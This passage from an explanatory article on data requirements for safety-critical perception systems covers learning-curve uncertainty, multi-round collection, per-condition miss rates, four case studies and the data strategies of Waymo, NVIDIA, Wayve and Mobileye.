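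A dollar per image may be too low for difficult labels. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) cites figures of 15 to 40 seconds for an annotator to outline one object. At ten cars per image, 100,000 driving images would take one person between 170 and 460 days of round-the-clock work, or three times as long at eight hours a day.

### What uncertain fits do to it

The engineers don't know the true curves. Suppose the pilot has measured the web-pretrained detector's miss rate at 1,000 images correctly, but the exponent could be anywhere from −0.28 to −0.32. Then:

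- At 10,000 images, the miss rate is between 4.8 and 5.3 percent, well below the 8.0 percent from scratch in either case.
- Reaching 3 percent takes between 44,000 and 76,000 images.
- The curves cross somewhere between 3.5 million and 180 billion images.

The choice of starting point is therefore safe, the collection budget is uncertain by almost a factor of two, and the crossing point is close to meaningless. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The invented formulas predict a miss rate of 0.5 percent at 22 million images, but if the real curve levels off at 1 percent, no number of images will bring the rate down to 0.5 percent. Hoiem and colleagues found that when they fitted curves to four measurements, the estimated floor varied widely, while the error at a given dataset size and the local slope stayed fairly stable. They advise comparing those two figures. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a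 database of learning curves, shows that curves are often less well behaved than researchers had thought.

Lucas and colleagues measured how errors in the fit affect data collection. In one example, a classifier needed 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67 percent accuracy. Four kinds of curve, fitted to results from up to 600,000 images, were off by only 1 to 6 points when predicting accuracy, but by 120,000 to 310,000 images when predicting how many were needed. Extrapolating from a tenth of the data produced much larger errors, and a power law could lead a team with only one round of collection to gather as little as 43 percent of the images it needed.

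The proposed remedy is to collect data in up to five rounds, refit the curve after each one, and aim slightly above the real target, by a margin tuned on an earlier dataset. With five rounds and this margin, estimates from the power law led to collecting at least 7 percent more ImageNet images than necessary, instead of too few. With a single round, the same kind of margin led to collecting more than 24 times the necessary data on a road-mapping task, so the margin does not remove the need for multiple rounds. These results come from simulations that kept the network and sampling method fixed, which real projects seldom do.

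Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, add money to the calculation. The team pays c for each example and a penalty P if it misses its target by the deadline. With one round left, it should choose the dataset size q that minimises

c × (q − q₀) + P × (1 − F(q)),

where q₀ is the number of examples it already has and F(q) is the probability that q examples are enough. A large penalty or cheap data makes it worth collecting well beyond the best guess. The method also handles several sources with different prices, such as staged and ordinary encounters.

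Buying data in more rounds reduces the expected cost. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 images and consider 44,000, 57,000 and 76,000 equally likely to be the number they need. To be sure of reaching the target in one round, they have to buy 75,000 more. If they can stop and test at each of the three sizes, they buy 58,000 more on average. In a safety project, however, the penalty for missing the target must be a delayed launch or a narrower ODD. If launching anyway is an option, the formula only assigns a monetary cost to the pedestrians the system fails to detect.

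### Why the average is the wrong curve

All these figures are average miss rates. At 10,000 images, the averages of 8.0 and 5.0 percent could conceal this invented breakdown:

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | From scratch | Web-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight or lamplight | 95% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Unlit path at night | 5% | 15.6% | 20.2% |
| Average | | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Web pretraining lowers the average by three points and raises the miss rate in the dark, where the shuttle has the least other help. To take this into account, the engineers can divide the miss rate in each safety-relevant condition by the limit for that condition, and compare the detectors by the highest ratio:

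worst ratio = max over conditions k of (miss rate in k / limit in k).

If the limits are 5 percent in the light and 10 percent in the dark, the worst ratio is 1.56 for the detector trained from scratch and 2.02 for the pretrained one. Both ratios exceed 1, so neither detector is acceptable. The next step would be to freeze the backbone or stage more night encounters, since a dataset of 10,000 images with this mix has only 500 from the unlit path.

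The engineers also need enough validation data to see such a difference. If they test each detector on a separate sample, they need about 550 night encounters per detector for a gap of 4.6 points to equal two standard errors. They usually need fewer if they test both detectors on the same encounters.

Learning curves for separate conditions can differ a lot. In the NVIDIA driving study, Naumann and colleagues predicted from the smaller datasets that reaching a certain error on turns would take 2,789 hours of data, but it took 8,192. Their forecast for driving as a whole was also too optimistic, but by less. Adding side cameras reduced error by 4 to 5 percent for turns and lane changes but left the overall error almost unchanged, so a team that looked only at the average would have thought the extra cameras were useless.

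### Four cases

The same steps lead to different choices of data for different systems. The decisions below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and a team's own curves could overturn any of them.

| | Hospital shuttle | Runway detection | Open urban driving | Chest X-ray triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closed | Mostly | Very | Open | Closed in viewpoint, open in patients and diseases |
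| What else catches a miss | Lidar, low speed | Pilot, other navigation | Other sensors, a check on the planned path | The radiologist who reads every image |
| Pretraining | Web images | Optional | Web images and broad driving data | Web images, then public chest X-rays |
| Fine-tuning | Site recordings, many staged | Simulated and real approaches | Fleet recordings, with extra rare scenes | The hospital's own labelled X-rays |
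| Testing | Sealed site recordings | Real approaches | Random drives in each city, plus rare scenes | Consecutive X-rays from the hospital |
| Monitoring | Web-trained features, compared with site images | Agreement with the navigation system | A separate safety layer | Image checks, disagreements with radiologists |

**Hospital shuttle.** The route is fixed but the people along it vary, and some of the most vulnerable are too rare to record in large numbers. Web pretraining is most valuable in this situation, so the engineers should start with a frozen web-pretrained backbone, spend most of the recording budget on staged night encounters, and test only on unpublished recordings from the site.

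The engineers can also decide in advance what would make them reconsider the decision. At their limit of one failure per 10,000 encounters, the shuttle would average 0.6 failures in a month of 6,000 encounters. Three or more would occur in only 2.3 percent of months, so three is a reasonable trigger for a review of the data. Some failures can be identified from the recording without an annotator, such as when the detector first finds a person at 8 metres who was in plain view at 15. The engineers should investigate every failure, even when there are fewer than three in a month, and repeat the pilot when the hospital changes the lamps or the route.

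**Runway detection.** A runway is a large painted rectangle at a surveyed position, and aircraft approach it from a narrow range of angles. Few web photographs show that view, but a simulator can render it thousands of times. Footage of real approaches is expensive to collect, so pretraining could still help with haze or low sun, and the engineers should measure whether it does. If the curves with and without pretraining are close, a small network with fully documented data is the better choice because it gives regulators less to question and is easier to verify mathematically. The National Academies committee says current methods for proving properties of neural networks are orders of magnitude behind modern perception models and are difficult to apply even to fairly small networks.

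Testing needs to include real aircraft approaches, because the failure probability in the simulated runway study depended on an assumed distribution of approach angles. A new airport, a snow-covered runway or a closed runway with unfamiliar markings would be a reason to reconsider the choice of dataset.

**Open urban driving.** No team can list everything in a city, and the share of new encounters falls slowly however long the cars drive. Broad data are therefore necessary for pretraining, and most of the fine-tuning data must come from the fleet itself. Random drives show how the system performs in ordinary traffic, but a second test set must concentrate on rare scenes, as Waymo's public dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) does. It scores a planned path by how well it matches paths that human raters preferred, rather than by its distance from the path the recorded driver took. This suits rare scenes,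 where swerving and stopping may both be sensible. Waymo released the ratings for the validation scenes but not for the test scenes.

Synthetic scenes can add to the training data. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, 2026) reports that generating rare driving scenes from a mixture of sources made driving models significantly more robust in rare events. But synthetic scenes can't replace real ones in the test set, because the generator may leave out whatever makes the real scenes hard.

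In **chest X-ray triage**, the system only reorders the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. If the system misses a collapsed lung, the patient waits as long as they would have without the system. A miss rate that would be intolerable in a driving system may therefore be acceptable, provided the triage system doesn't flag so many healthy patients that urgent cases wait longer.

Labels need a clinician's time, so the labelled dataset will be small and pretraining should help a lot. Further pretraining on chest X-rays improved results in the medical-imaging study, most of all on images from another hospital. But adding data from the right field doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), a study of wildlife photographs, pretraining on another wildlife collection as well as ImageNet only shortened fine-tuning.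 The hospital should test both options.

Here too, the average may hide poor performance in the worst condition. A chest drain usually means doctors have already treated the collapsed lung, so a network that learns to recognise the drain will miss the untreated patients, who most need to be found. The hospital would have to reopen the decision if it bought a new scanner, and above all if it let radiologists skip the images the system ranks as normal, because then nobody would catch the system's misses.

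### What developers of self-driving cars do

Published descriptions from the industry show how companies combine broad and specific data, though they contain little evidence about which combination is best.

**Waymo** runs driverless taxis. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a foundation model with two parts that take in sensor data. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model that draws on the general knowledge of Google's Gemini and is fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the vision-language model can suggest another route. The full models are too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate onboard validation layer checks the paths the driving model proposes.

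This arrangement resembles the one proposed for the shuttle, with broad pretraining, context-specific fine-tuning and an independent check. Waymo also writes that it now has far more driverless than manually driven mileage, and that neither simulation nor test drivers can replace the driverless data. A hospital that has not yet run a shuttle has no such data.

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. These figures are for the whole system. Waymo's post doesn't include how the cars perform without the knowledge from Gemini, or how often the validation layer rejects a path, so readers can't tell from it how much either contributes.

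**NVIDIA** supplies models for other companies to adapt. AutoConnectedCar (2026) reports that its Alpamayo family includes a 10-billion-parameter driving model and an open dataset of more than 1,700 hours. According to TechTime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, NVIDIA trains the model on real and synthetic data, and carmakers can retrain it on their own data. The model passes its planned path to a conventional control layer that handles safety constraints. One reason for such layers, according to the National Academies committee, is that existing verification methods cannot feasibly be scaled to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models.

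NVIDIA's research dataset is broad but still designed. Naumann and colleagues kept the training, validation and test regions geographically separate and matched each to a target mix. About 84 percent of the data is from daytime and 9 percent from night, and 5 percent is from roads with snow or ice. This mix is good for measuring average driving, but a hospital with a dark car park would want a different one.

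**Wayve**, a British company, argues that sufficiently varied driving data makes local data unnecessary. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one Wayve model drove in 90 cities in 90 days with no regional fine-tuning. The training data came from the company's fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and from partners. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14 percent). CleanTechnica (2026) quotes a later claim of more than 500 cities, with training data from over 70 countries.

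A human supervised this driving, and Wayve's written account gives the hours and cities but not how often the supervisor had to take over. Without that number, nobody can tell how safe the model was in a new city. An earlier result suggests that local data still help. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports the company's claim that after 500 hours of additional American data, its model came close to performing as well on American roads as on British ones. Morningstar's *Wayve agrees deal with UK government to boost self-driving car tech* reports that Wayve plans to begin commercial robotaxi trials in London in 2026. Those trials could provide stronger evidence.

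**Mobileye**, which makes driver-assistance systems, puts more weight on finding specific failures. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) write that more data, larger models and more computation help, but are too slow a way to reach very low error in rare, safety-critical scenes. They separate finding failures from fixing them, and describe Meteor, an in-house tool for finding them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes turning the unusual cases into targeted training. The company relies on simulation for planning. In TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shashua says that real-world data are enough to train visual perception, but that planning needs far more data because a car's actions change what others do.

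Learning curves support Mobileye's argument. With the exponent of −0.30 from the invented example, cutting the miss rate to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as much data. Research is divided on whether scale alone makes cars drive better. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), failures in simulated driving fell along a power law as pretraining computation increased, whereas the NVIDIA models soon levelled off in simulation. The studies used different models and simulators, so they don't directly contradict each other, and a power law also implies diminishing returns.

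Each company also has a commercial interest in its answer. Wayve sells software that it says needs little local data, Mobileye promotes its own search tools, and NVIDIA sells the computers that train large models. An independent team could test their claims by training one copy of a model on random driving data and another on targeted data, with the same budget for each, and counting failures in rare scenes that are in neither dataset.
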